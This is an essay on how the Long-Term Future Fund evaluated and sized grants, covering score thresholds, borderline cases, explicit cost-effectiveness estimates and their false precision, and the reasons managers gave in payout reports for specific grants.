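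The descriptions of the applicants differ most between groups. Every group has at least one stipend for AI safety research, so the type of work doesn't separate them. But the researcher in the first group comes highly recommended, the one in the third is gifted, and the one in the fourth has already had a grant and achieved little with it. The size of the grant doesn't separate the groups either. The second group includes both the $7,500 stipend and $120,000 for a year of research on the inner workings of language models, while the $2,000 conference trip is in the last group because the managers didn't think the student's research was particularly useful.

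Zhang wrote these descriptions after he knew how the managers had scored the real applications, so a word like "gifted" may only reflect a good score. He and Parikh also said they had left out most of what they knew about each applicant's ability and fit with the project, although both strongly affected real decisions. They advised applicants not to imitate the projects in the top groups, because a person's fit with a project and enthusiasm for it mattered so much.

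Managers scored most carefully near the threshold, which was 2.5 for most of those six months, so the boundary between the first two groups is probably less reliable than the one between the third and fourth.

Zhang and Parikh had given every application in a group the same chance of being picked. A reader pointed out that this was a problem because donors care about where each dollar goes, and grants varied widely in size. The middle 90% of LTFF grants ranged from about $2,000 to $169,000. If a group contains one grant of $120,000 and ten of $4,000, a random pick has a 10 in 11 chance of being a small grant, although three-quarters of the money goes to the large one. The reader suggested making the chance proportional to the size of the grant, and Zhang agreed that this was a good point.

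When money was tight, the managers also considered a project's field as well as its score. The first group includes the $4,000 visit to a biosecurity organization, but some managers and advisers thought the fund shouldn't make any biosecurity grants if it had only $100,000. According to one of Zhang's colleagues, the managers decided in September 2023 to give nearly all of their limited money to research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. A biosecurity project could then lose to an alignment project with a lower score.

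Zhang and Parikh published the examples to raise money, but they also told some donors to give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy added $2 to each $1 donated, so the fund received $3. A donor who thought the $2 would otherwise do no good could count all $3, and should choose another charity only if it did more than three times as much good per dollar as the LTFF. If the donor thought Open Philanthropy would spend the $2 equally well elsewhere, they should count only their own dollar and give to any charity that was better than the LTFF.

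### A threshold in dollars per unit of risk

None of the five groups comes with an estimate of how much risk a dollar would remove. NunoSempere (2026) tried to estimate a funding threshold in those terms in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he had written a few years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He took the total money available for reducing this risk and assumed that spending all of it would eliminate the risk. This gave a cost of about $5.4 million for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, with a range from $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thought funders should be eager to support any work that could reduce risk at that cost.

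He set a second price, an upper limit, by imagining a project that employed 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminated a 100% risk. That came to about $3 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Zhang had once given a figure between the two prices, $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants available.

To be worth making, a $40,000 grant would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 1.4 million at Sempere's lower price, or by between 1 in 25 million and 1 in 250 million at Zhang's prices. No one could observe whether a four-month fellowship had reduced the risk by such small amounts. A manager could multiply together guesses about each step between the fellowship and a safer world, but the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is as large as the difference between the two ends of Zhang's range.

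NunoSempere also considered, but rejected, a standard under which a project would deserve money if it was better than the LTFF's marginal grant. One reason was that the fund's marginal grants got worse fairly quickly as it received more money, so the standard would keep moving. Another was that the fund's managers spent so little time on each application that an evaluator with more time ought to be able to find better projects.

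### The borderline applicant

The same Long-Term Future Fund post contains Zhang's description of the typical borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university with above-average ability and an uncompelling proposal. Some had a mentor, perhaps a fairly prominent researcher, who was excited about a project when the fund's managers and some of their advisers were not. Others wanted to take a course on AI safety, or to read until they had a view of which global dangers were most urgent. They had often been to effective altruism events or joined a reading group.

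Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0. The fund would therefore have paid this graduate in October 2022 and narrowly turned them down in June 2023. Even in August, when the threshold was 2.9, he described such applications as fairly close to the bar.

Some readers took the examples personally. One, who worked on software for effective altruism projects, commented that the post made them somewhat more inclined to think their work wasn't worth funding, and that perhaps they should earn money to donate instead.

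### Cases near the threshold in late 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the fund published ten more fictionalized cases, based on applications it had narrowly rejected in roughly the previous three months. One person asked for $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models. One of their papers had placed in the top three in a competition at a leading machine learning conference, and an earlier, smaller LTFF grant had gone fairly well, though its results weren't among the best 5% from the previous year's grantees. A software engineer who had spent seven years at well-known technology companies asked for $50,000 to cover six months at half his old salary while he moved into AI safety. A British researcher at a Washington think tank needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require permanent residence.

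All three sound stronger than the graduate who would have passed a year earlier. In June 2024 Zhang and colleagues told donors that the threshold had since fallen and that the fund would now narrowly accept the grants on the list. An applicant like the software engineer could have been rejected and then funded a few months later with the same skills and proposal.

The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2024 list has nine cases, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. The smallest was for a researcher with a full-time industry job to spend weekends trying to replace small parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The largest, for three years of PhD work on predicting how AI systems will behave, comes to less than $5,000 a month. An expert in international law wanted $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI, after other funders had paid for the earlier parts.

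One reader complained that the list didn't show which of these projects had passed. The introduction describes them as narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, but the closing lines describe them as at or just below the threshold, which could mean the fund turned them all down. The descriptions are also almost entirely favorable. For example, one applicant wanted $105,000 to develop security standards for companies that make DNA to order. This person had already advised such companies and government agencies, and had seen international groups adopt proposed screening guidelines. The score would have been higher if the managers hadn't had some reservation about the applicant or the project, but they didn't publish what it was.

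## When fund managers made explicit estimates, and whether they should have made more

The only published figure for how often Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations is a guess of 5% to 20% of grants. The person answering for the fund gave this range in the comments on its April 2023 report, but said they did not have a great sense of the number.

The fund paid out 327 grants in the sixteen months that Bergal and her colleagues covered in that report, so the guess implies calculations for about 16 to 65 of them, or one to four a month for the whole team. But the donor had asked about evaluations, which include rejected applications. The fund accepted half of the applications that got past the first quick look, so managers evaluated roughly 650, and the same percentages would give 33 to 130 calculations.

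Some calculations covered more than one grant. According to the same reply, a manager often received several similar applications and had no reason to repeat the arithmetic for each. In another reply, someone said they had made BOTECs for whole classes of grants, including independent researchers, websites and various kinds of community building, and then mostly applied rough heuristics to individual applications. A manager could therefore fund a researcher's stipend without a calculation for that project, while relying partly on an earlier calculation about stipends in general.

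### Comparing grants without a calculation

Another reply in the Long-Term Future Fund thread described a method somewhere between calculation and intuition. This person kept in mind a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making, and compared new applications with it. If the breakeven grant cost $20,000 and someone applied for $50,000, the evaluator would ask whether two projects like the new one would do more good than five breakeven grants, since both sets would cost $100,000.

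Comparing a project with a breakeven grant saves the evaluator from deciding what AI safety research is worth to the world, because that value affects both sides of the comparison. But if the breakeven grant is a waste of money, a slightly better project may be too, and the evaluator won't learn this from the comparison.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, a manager said that applications' scores varied more within fields than between them, so the manager hadn't thought especially deeply about how to rank the fields. One hard comparison involved the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting methods. The fund had given it $50,000, and it could have used much more. The managers didn't give more mainly because they were unsure how much general improvements in government help the long-term future compared with work aimed at a particular danger, and a calculation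 would have required them to estimate this.

Managers also reasoned about averages without using numbers. Asked in 2023 to compare the LTFF with other funders, Zhang wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports longtermist projects, made some grants he considered rather bad. He hadn't seen it produce more great successes to make up for them, so he guessed that its average grant was worse than the LTFF's. Putting this argument in a spreadsheet would require estimating how often each fund's grants turned out very well or very badly.

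The fund had no calculation software of its own. One manager told Zhang's questioners that they had been using Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs. The manager liked it but still found it slow.

### An estimate for a small grant

A basic estimate for a research grant looks like this:

return per dollar = (chance of success × chance that someone uses the result × value if they do − value expected without the grant) ÷ cost

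In an invented example, someone asks for $35,000 to spend six months developing a test for whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. The manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the test works and, if it does, a 10% chance that an AI company adopts it. The manager would consider adoption as good as another $5 million for the fund's marginal grants. Multiplying these gives an expected value of $150,000.

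The applicant might do the work anyway. If there is a 40% chance that another funder would pay for it, $60,000 of the expected value would exist without the LTFF, and the grant adds the other $90,000. Dividing that by $35,000 gives a return of about 2.6. The manager is measuring value in dollars spent on marginal grants, so a marginal grant has a return of 1, and this project looks well worth funding.

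The table shows what happens if the manager changes two of the inputs by a factor of ten.

| Chance that a company uses a working test | Return if use is worth $5 million | Return if use is worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 26 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 2.6 |

All four combinations are defensible, since nobody has good data on how often companies adopt tests by independent researchers or on how much a test improves safety. Yet the highest return is a hundred times the lowest, and one of the four combinations would lead the manager to reject the grant.

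The chance of success can't change the answer as much, because raising it from 30% to certainty would only multiply the return by a little over three. But if the chance of other funding were 95% instead of 40%, the grant would add only $7,500 of value and the return would fall to 0.2. A manager could learn more about the chance of other funding by emailing another funder than by thinking harder about the value of the test.

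The calculation also leaves out what the grant might do for the applicant's career. One of the managers answering Zhang's questioners wrote that, for many people on marginal alignment grants, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. If the invented applicant has a 5% chance of a career worth $1 million, with the same 40% chance that it would have happened without the grant, this adds $30,000 and raises the return from 2.6 to 3.4. For a beginner with a weak proposal, the career benefit could be nearly all of the grant's value.

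When someone asked how large a donation in 2028 would do as much good as a researcher's work, the same manager published an estimate. A marginal alignment researcher cost about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $1 million at once, which grows to $1.6 million after five years at the same rate. The manager concluded that someone about as good as the marginal researcher would be worth $1 million to $2 million in 2028 donations, and thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much and a few perhaps a hundred times. A colleague's wild guess was $500,000 to $10 million.

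The manager acknowledged that researchers don't work forever and that AI might force them to retire. If that happened after five years, the $1 million estimate would fall to about $380,000. This kind of estimate infers a researcher's value from what funders pay for one, so it is useful to someone choosing between donating and doing research. But a fund manager who used it to decide whether to pay the researcher would be reasoning in a circle, because it already assumes that researchers are worth what funders pay.

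### When a calculation is worth making

A calculation helps only if it might change the decision. Its expected benefit is the chance that it corrects a mistake, multiplied by how much harm that mistake would do, minus the expected harm from turning good decisions into bad ones. That benefit has to be worth more than the evaluator's time.

Suppose an evaluator's time costs $100 an hour, so a five-hour calculation costs $500. A manager is inclined to approve a $35,000 grant that seems worth $45,000. If there is a 20% chance that the calculation will correctly show the grant to be worth only $10,000, the fund has a 20% chance of saving $25,000, which is worth $5,000, or ten times the cost of the calculation. If the project had seemed worth $200,000 and the chance of such a discovery was 1%, the benefit would be $250, which is less than the calculation costs, and the manager should just approve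 the grant.

A fund can lose far more by mistakenly rejecting an application than by mistakenly approving one. If it grants $35,000 to a harmless project that achieves nothing, it loses $35,000. If it rejects a $35,000 application for a project worth $350,000, it loses $315,000, since it can still do $35,000 worth of good with the money it kept. When a manager is about to reject an application, a calculation with a 5% chance of revealing such a project is therefore worth almost $16,000. So a fund that believes in hits-based giving should probably calculate more often for applications it is about to reject than for those it is about to approve.

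An hour of an LTFF manager's time may have been worth more than $100, because managers had few hours and a long queue. Habryka estimated in Zhang's question session that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or roughly 3,000 hours. In 2022 those grants were worth about $10 million, or around $3,300 for each hour of work. If an hour of ordinary evaluation made the grants 10% more valuable, it was worth $330, and a five-hour calculation cost $1,650, which is still less than the $5,000 benefit in the borderline case.

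The later, higher bar would have excluded 28% of 2022 grants. If most of those grants warranted an explicit estimate, then estimating 5% of grants was too few and 20% was about right.

This depends on the calculations being informative. A manager can't use an estimate that could be anywhere from 0.26 to 26 to determine whether a project's true return is 0.9 or 1.1. Making the estimate is more likely to help by getting the manager to consider an input they had skipped, such as the chance that someone else would pay. A manager might get much of this benefit from a list of questions, without a calculation.

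Calculations for a whole class of grants take much less time per grant. Ten hours spent on an estimate for independent researchers' stipends comes to twenty minutes per grant if the fund makes thirty of them. But a class estimate can't show which of the thirty applicants is exceptional. If scores differ more within classes than between them, as the manager in 2020 found for fields, fund managers would still have to judge most of the difference between grants by intuition.

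Some managers doubted that better numbers would change what they funded. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, one manager expected that most research on the fund's big uncertainties would provide too little evidence to change their decisions. In 2023 another thought that, for most grants, shifting the forecast date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas) by a few years would matter less than knowing the exact year. The questioner disagreed, arguing that if there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2023 or 2024, alignment research wouldn't be ready in time and most of the money should go to campaigns for a global moratorium.

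Both could be right. The date might matter little when choosing which of two alignment researchers should get a stipend, but a great deal when deciding whether the fund should pay for alignment research at all. A fund that considers only the applications it receives will tend to underestimate the value of calculations that inform the second decision.

### The case for more estimates

Zhang, a fund manager, wrote in 2023 that if the people funding this work were "good consequentialists", they would have detailed estimates of the value of different grants and grantmakers, models showing which assumptions favored which funder, and careful evaluations of past grants. He said they weren't competent enough to have these.

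In a post on funding thresholds, NunoSempere made a more practical case. He reviewed methods for judging spending on existential risk and ruled out the most rigorous. Randomized trials are impossible because there is only one world, and he thought Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed to a result, were even less feasible. He gave a "maybe" to direct estimates of how much risk a project removes and to estimates of projects' relative value. He recommended estimating intermediate outputs and checking the results against rough thresholds.

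The LTFF could use the number of beginners who go on to full-time AI safety jobs as an intermediate output. If twenty $35,000 stipends produce four such people who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, each costs $175,000. The fund could check that number within a few years. It would still have to judge whether a new researcher is worth $175,000, but it could make that judgment once and apply it to many grants.

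By the time NunoSempere published the post in 2026, he had lost some of his enthusiasm. He doubted he could produce such work again, because he no longer thought it worth the effort given how funding institutions behave.

Other funders do estimate the value of uncertain projects. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* defines one unit of benefit as the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year in the United States. The funder's bar is slightly over 2,000 units per dollar. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a health grant has to save a healthy year for just under $50. For a group that recruits donors, it might estimate how much the group could raise for highly cost-effective charities.

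That last kind of estimate starts speculatively, much like an LTFF grant, but it ends with money going to charities whose effects people have studied. An estimate for alignment research ends with a change in the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. So Open Philanthropy's practice supports calculating the early steps of an LTFF grant more than the final step.

### False precision

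The last step can produce absurd results. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* uses a price of £5,000 per life saved to estimate the value of a 0.01% cut in the total risk of extinction. The estimates range from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10^55, depending on how many people might live in the future. All the money in the world is probably between £10^13 and £10^14. An evaluator who picks one point in that range and reports a grant's value to two significant digits hasn't learned anything about the grant.

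Estimates can have large errors even when the data are good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, builds detailed models for grants that are usually much larger than the LTFF's. In *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen discusses a grant that turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as expected. He concludes that the estimates GiveWell makes when deciding on grants are pretty noisy.

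Noise also creates a bias called the optimizer's curse, because a funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high. Critics wanted GiveWell to deal with this by modeling uncertainty explicitly, for example by running a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* replies that the organization already mostly addresses the problem by adjusting important inputs skeptically. GiveWell plans to do this more consistently and to check more routinely how much the result depends on each input.

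An LTFF manager made a similar adjustment without a model. In the fund's 2020 session, the manager said they assumed a project had low expected value unless they saw a clear case for it. They reasoned that most projects don't improve the long-term future, or people would already have dealt with the biggest risks. They admitted that this was hard to test, because nobody sees how rejected projects would have gone.

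If returns and errors both vary by multiples (more exactly, if both are lognormal), the adjusted central estimate is *m*^(1 − *w*) × *e*^*w*, where *m* is the return of a typical project, *e* is the estimate for this one, and *w* is the weight that the estimate deserves, between 0 and 1. The weight is *T*² ÷ (*T*² + *N*²), where *T* is the spread of true returns and *N* is the spread of errors, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

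Suppose a typical project returns 0.1 and a manager estimates a return of 26, the highest in the table. If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, *w* is 0.5 and the revised figure is 1.6, so the manager should still fund the project. If the errors are twice as large, *w* is 0.2, the revised figure is 0.3, and the project looks bad. So a manager needs some idea of how wrong their estimates usually are to decide whether to fund a project with an estimated return of 26.

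False precision is a good reason to distrust a single-number estimate, but a manager who gives the project a +4 by intuition is also guessing whether anyone will use the test and how much that would matter.

### Large payoffs and safe choices

The central estimate can also mislead in hits-based giving. A project with a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of being worth $10 million has a central estimate of zero and an average value of $100,000. The average is the better guide for a fund that makes hundreds of grants. That average depends entirely on how the fund judges the 1% case, but an intuitive decision depends on the same judgment.

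Some people worried more about which projects the fund would favor if managers had to justify every decision. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, a reader suspected that the fund was choosing grants that looked sensible to informed donors, and missing some that only a manager with private knowledge would support. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure toward lower-risk grants, and thought it had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. A colleague thought that grants donors could understand made the fund more accountable and probably brought in more money, so a somewhat less valuable set of grants might do more good in total.

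Calculations needn't favor safe projects. In the table, a 1% chance of something worth $50 million has the same expected return as a 10% chance of something worth $5 million. Calculations would favor safe projects if managers entered only the benefits they could defend in public, such as papers published or people trained, and left out the unlikely success that really interested them.

### Forecasts and the time they take

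Estimates are also useful after a grant, for checking whether the manager's judgment was good. In 2020 a donor asked the managers whether they forecast the outcomes of grants, and Habryka replied that they hadn't. In his experience at LessWrong, the online forum he ran, writing a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours, and it took a lot of time to get five rather disagreeable people to accept the same wording. At that rate, forecasts for 250 grants a year would take at least 1,250 to 2,500 hours, on top of the roughly 3,000 hours the fund had in 2023.

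The questioner answered that managers didn't have to agree, because each could forecast whichever outcomes they found meaningful, and the fund could later ignore any badly worded questions. Another participant in the Long-Term Future Fund discussion suggested choosing a trusted outsider who would probably hear about the project anyway, and predicting whether that person would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. This would take a few minutes per grant and produce results within a year, but it would test whether managers can predict an informed person's opinion, not whether the grant did good.

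One manager was excited about making quick forecasts for perhaps half of the approved grants. Another thought that the scores from −5 to +5 already provided much of the benefit. For example, the fund could look back at grants whose scores had varied widely between managers to learn whether it should back projects that only one person loved. But a score isn't a prediction of a specific event, so a manager who gave a +4 can always find a reason to think it was deserved. Managers sometimes wrote down informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, but in 2020 they had no regular process for doing so. Three years later, Zhang still listed careful evaluation of past grants among the things a more competent funder would have.

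## What the payout reports give as reasons for grants

In 2019 the LTFF gave written reasons in its payout reports for every grant in a round, but by 2023 it did so for fewer than one in twenty.

| Report | Period | Grants | Grants with written reasons | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | One round in early 2019 | 23 recommended, worth $923,150 | 23 | About 40 to well over 1,000 words |
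| April 2023 | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 paid, worth $12.16 million | 15 | About 50 to 700 words |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 11 months | 141 paid, worth $5.36 million | 6 | About 200 to 500 words |

The final version of the first report, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), has only 21 grants, worth $875,150. The managers had recommended two others. CEA rejected one, for $20,000, first on legal grounds and later because it fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded the other, for $28,000, while CEA was still considering it. The managers' reasons for recommending these two grants still show how they judged applications.

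Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 explanations in 2019, though he later gave the number as 14. Matt Wage wrote four, Alex Zhu three and Helen Toner one. The length of each explanation depended mostly on how much time its writer had. Wage's entry for a $26,250 biosecurity summit is two sentences long and doesn't say why the fund supported it. Habryka wrote well over 1,000 words about a $150,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, much of it about his worries that the organization was getting worse.

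Managers soon found long explanations hard to keep up. *Long Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020) includes an apology for its shorter explanations and gives only a 40% chance that longer ones would be written for that round or the next. In the April 2023 report, most grants have one line in a table. The fund seems to have published no payout report for the period after March 2024, although it didn't close until August 2026.

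The three reports contain 44 written explanations. The eight grants discussed most closely below come from six managers. They include one that readers disputed and several that the managers had doubts about.

### Betting on people

In 2019 Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, who wanted to find ways to prove what an AI system can and can't represent internally. A program that can only represent positions on a Go board, for example, can't plan to take over the world. Zhu thought the research direction was promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He also disclosed that they had founded a software company together. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were to assess the quality of the work afterwards.

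Zhu gave the same two reasons, in almost the same words, for the other two $30,000 grants he wrote up in the Long-Term Future Fund's report. He didn't say what he had learned from the conversations, so the reasons were useful mainly to donors who trusted his judgment.

Zhang gave more detail about his first substantial investigation, of a $200,000 grant in February 2022 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. According to his notes in Bergal's April 2023 report, his two main reasons were that the grant would bring three very good software engineers into effective altruism, and that the founders already worked well together and were adding features much faster than other forecasting projects. He had also heard good things from early users. These reasons were enough for him without relying on any view about whether play-money markets would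 improve the world.

The grant paid for four months of work by three people, at a rate equivalent to $200,000 a year each. Zhang thought this was well worth it at the time. By June 2023 he was less sure, partly because effective altruism had lost so much funding that spending $200,000 was arguably much more costly than before. If he had written an estimate in 2022, he could have updated the value of money in it to see whether the grant still looked worthwhile.

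A manager's opinion of a person could outweigh his opinion of the research, as it did with Alex Turner. The fund first gave Turner a grant in 2019 and supported him several more times. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for another year of his research, including work on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's values. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's research, but thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best in recent years.

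Habryka had expected the approach Turner was working on to be fruitless, but Turner found more of interest in it than Habryka had thought possible. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. This is a good argument for a funder who makes many grants in the same field. If Turner's results convinced Habryka that the approach was three times as likely to succeed as he had thought, they would also affect his decisions about other applicants who wanted to work on it.

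### The Harry Potter grant

Readers' longest objection in 2019 was to a $28,000 grant for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as prizes to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. The book is a long work of fan fiction in which the characters use scientific reasoning to understand the wizarding world.

Habryka considered what reading the book does to people, whether olympiad participants were a good audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He judged the book's effects partly from having seen many of the most capable people in his community join through it, including some of the fund's managers and grantees. He thought the participants were exceptionally able and young enough to change their plans. The team was the weakest part of the case, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin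 was working with two groups that had done similar projects, and Habryka saw little downside.

One reader replied that the grant felt right to Habryka but lacked evidence. The books cost about $43 each, while other books on effective altruism were cheaper and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. The reader also doubted that olympiad medalists needed help with reasoning. Yagudin answered that the organizers had read this book and that he didn't think they would have given out the alternatives. Habryka added that he wanted to help teenagers think better and wasn't trying to recruit them into effective altruism, which he thought would be wrong.

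Habryka's three questions are close to the factors in an explicit estimate, but he didn't put numbers on them. If a new research career is worth $1 million, as in the earlier invented examples, the books would be worth their price as long as each copy had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing one.

Habryka wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had read the book. If 100 out of 300,000 readers had gone on to such careers, the rate would be 1 in 3,000, and the grant would look excellent. But perhaps 90 of them would have done so without the book, in which case the rate would be 1 in 30,000 and the grant would fall just short. Habryka had noticed the successes in his own community, but the case for the grant depended just as much on how many readers the book had not affected and how many of the successes would have happened anyway.

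A calculation would also have made the reader's point about price more precise. To be equally good value, a $43 book has to be 4.3 times as likely as a $10 book to produce a research career. Habryka could still have argued that it was, since the organizers might have refused the cheaper book.

Habryka defended a different standard of evidence. He thought grantmakers should fund whatever they believe is most effective, even when they can't easily communicate the evidence to others, and then work hard to explain their reasons and find counterarguments. He explained his reasoning at length in this case, which gave readers much more to criticize than Wage's two sentences about the biosecurity summit did.

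### References and a split vote

Managers often relied on other people's opinions when they had doubts of their own. In March 2023 the fund gave $167,480 to four researchers who wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems from their internal activity, building on a method by Colin Burns and others. Thomas Larsen, the manager who wrote up the grant, asked whether success would help with alignment and how likely this team was to succeed.

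Larsen was lukewarm on both. He thought the method might help a company notice that its system was deceptive, but wouldn't help it fix the problem, because the detector would stop working once the company trained the system against it. The team's ideas seemed reasonable to him but not amazing, and none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made Larsen much more excited. Burns was well placed to judge an extension of his own work, though he may also have been pleased that people wanted to build on it. Larsen didn't say what either reference contained, so donors can't tell whether they addressed his doubts.

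Zhang had the same difficulty with a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. He asked an academic for frank feedback and then checked the academic's reasoning with a second biosecurity researcher. Both were positive. Zhang thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but wrote that he had to defer to advisers more than he would have liked.

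The managers disagreed more openly about a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The PI strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who looked closely weren't convinced it met the bar. Some managers worried that the nonprofit was taking on too much, and that newcomers who saw its work first might think less of the whole field. Habryka wasn't especially enthusiastic about any single project, but he had heard of many people the nonprofit had helped, and he thought good infrastructure often helps people in ways that are hard to point to.

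The grant passed after a vote. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund generally leaned toward funding when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because such grants seemed more likely to be hits. Averaging the scores wouldn't by itself favor these grants. If one manager gives a 5 and two neutral colleagues give a 1 each, the average is 2.3, which was too low for funding from late 2022 onward. The explanation doesn't include the scores, but for the policy to have had much effect, the neutral managers must have scored generously or changed their scores for a colleague who cared a great deal.

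### Numbers that managers had in front of them

Some applicants supplied data or calculations. Daniel Filan asked for money to make 12 more episodes of his podcast, AXRP, and included survey results on how people rated it against other resources. Bergal wrote that she hadn't looked at the results closely because she was already fairly strongly inclined to fund him. She had listened to or read several episodes, and thought informal conversations revealed researchers' motives and confidence better than papers did. The fund gave Filan $23,544, or just under $2,000 an episode. Not looking closely at the survey made sense if it was unlikely to change her mind, but Filan had already collected the data, and reading it would have taken a few minutes.

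In 2019, a researcher from ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after global disasters, applied unsuccessfully for a grant to study how society could cope if a solar storm or an attack disabled electricity around the world. He had built a model that gave more than 95% confidence that this work was more cost-effective for the long-term future than additional spending on AI safety, whether it used his own inputs or those of another researcher, Anders Sandberg.

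In a public reply that he described as quickly written, Habryka said he thought that civilizational collapse was a less important area than the ones he usually funded, that the group assumed food shortages were the main problem without showing it, and that some of its members had been difficult to work with. He also thought the group would struggle to hire people in Alaska, where it had its main office. He didn't discuss the model's inputs in the reply.

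There were good reasons to distrust the model. The applicant had an interest in the answer, and when his group asked eight researchers to fill in a similar model for disasters that damage agriculture, their results varied by a factor of nearly 10,000. But the model had separate inputs for most of the things Habryka doubted, and the applicant published a blank version for others to complete. If Habryka had filled it in, the two could have found out which inputs they disagreed about. Instead, as far as the public record shows, the decision rested on one person's quick intuition.

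The applicant had built his model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers. Guesstimate's creator, Ozzie Gooen, received $70,000 from the fund in the same round for a forecasting platform. Metaculus, a site that collects predictions, also received $70,000, and a third forecasting project received $27,000. These three grants, all meant to improve quantitative judgment, made up 18% of the money the managers recommended in that round. The managers used no estimates of their own to explain them.

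Only one of the 44 explanations quantifies cost-effectiveness. In February 2023 the fund gave $72,827 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a two-day workshop with about 40 people, half of them AI researchers from Japan. Parikh liked the idea because few people had tried to interest Japanese researchers in AI safety, but he was concerned about the integrity and judgment of Conjecture's chief executive. He also suspected that the company might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would in effect fund whatever else Conjecture did with the money it saved.

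Parikh estimated that these problems made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he added that the figure wasn't particularly reliable. He still approved the grant, so if he applied the discount consistently, he must have thought that without these problems the workshop would have been at least four times as cost-effective as a grant only just worth making. He didn't state this baseline or explain how he arrived at a quarter. Even so, donors learn more from his estimate than from a list of concerns, because they can see how heavily he weighed them.

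### Which reasons appear

The table shows what the authors of the eight explanations relied on.

| Grant | Author | Applicant's record or ability | Other people's opinions | Author's view of the work | Written calculation of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan, $30,000 | Zhu | Yes | No | Favorable | No |
| Harry Potter books, $28,000 | Habryka | Only through partner groups | No | Favorable | No |
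| Manifold Markets, $200,000 | Zhang | Yes | Yes | Not decisive | No |
| Turner (2023), $220,000 | Habryka | Yes | No | Mostly unfavorable | No |
| AXRP, $23,544 | Bergal | Yes | Very little | Favorable | No |
| Conjecture, $72,827 | Parikh | Yes, with concerns | Mainly a published critique | Favorable | Only a discount |
| Detecting dishonesty, $167,480 | Larsen | Somewhat | Yes | Mixed | No |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development, $99,330 | Zhang | Yes | Yes | Mixed | No |

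The most consistent reason for a grant is the author's opinion of the applicant. Managers funded people whose ideas they doubted, but the Harry Potter grant is the only one of the eight for which the author wrote almost nothing about the applicant's ability.

None of the other 36 explanations calculates a grant's value either. Roughly a third of all 44 cite other people's good opinions of the applicant or the work. A few mention a low cost, usually as a reason to worry less. Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for studying AI safety, and he accepted less checking partly because it was the smallest grant of the round. He came closest to comparing costs with benefits when he wrote that a $25,000 training camp would cost little relative to its expected impact.

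### How managers set the size of a grant

Managers did use arithmetic to decide how much to pay. Parikh described the procedure in an appendix to the April 2023 report. After deciding to fund an applicant, a manager estimated what that person could earn in industry for similar work in the place where they planned to live, then compared 70% of that figure with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager considered changing the amount based on factors such as the applicant's track record. The chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

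Suppose an engineer who could earn $160,000 a year applies for six months of funding. The rule would give her $56,000. Parikh wrote that managers were more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one, so the manager will probably offer less if she asks for $80,000, but she may well get just $35,000 if that is what she requests. In a later round, Robert Miles asked for a $71,000 stipend, well below what he could have earned elsewhere. The fund paid it, and Zhang counted the low price in the grant's favor.

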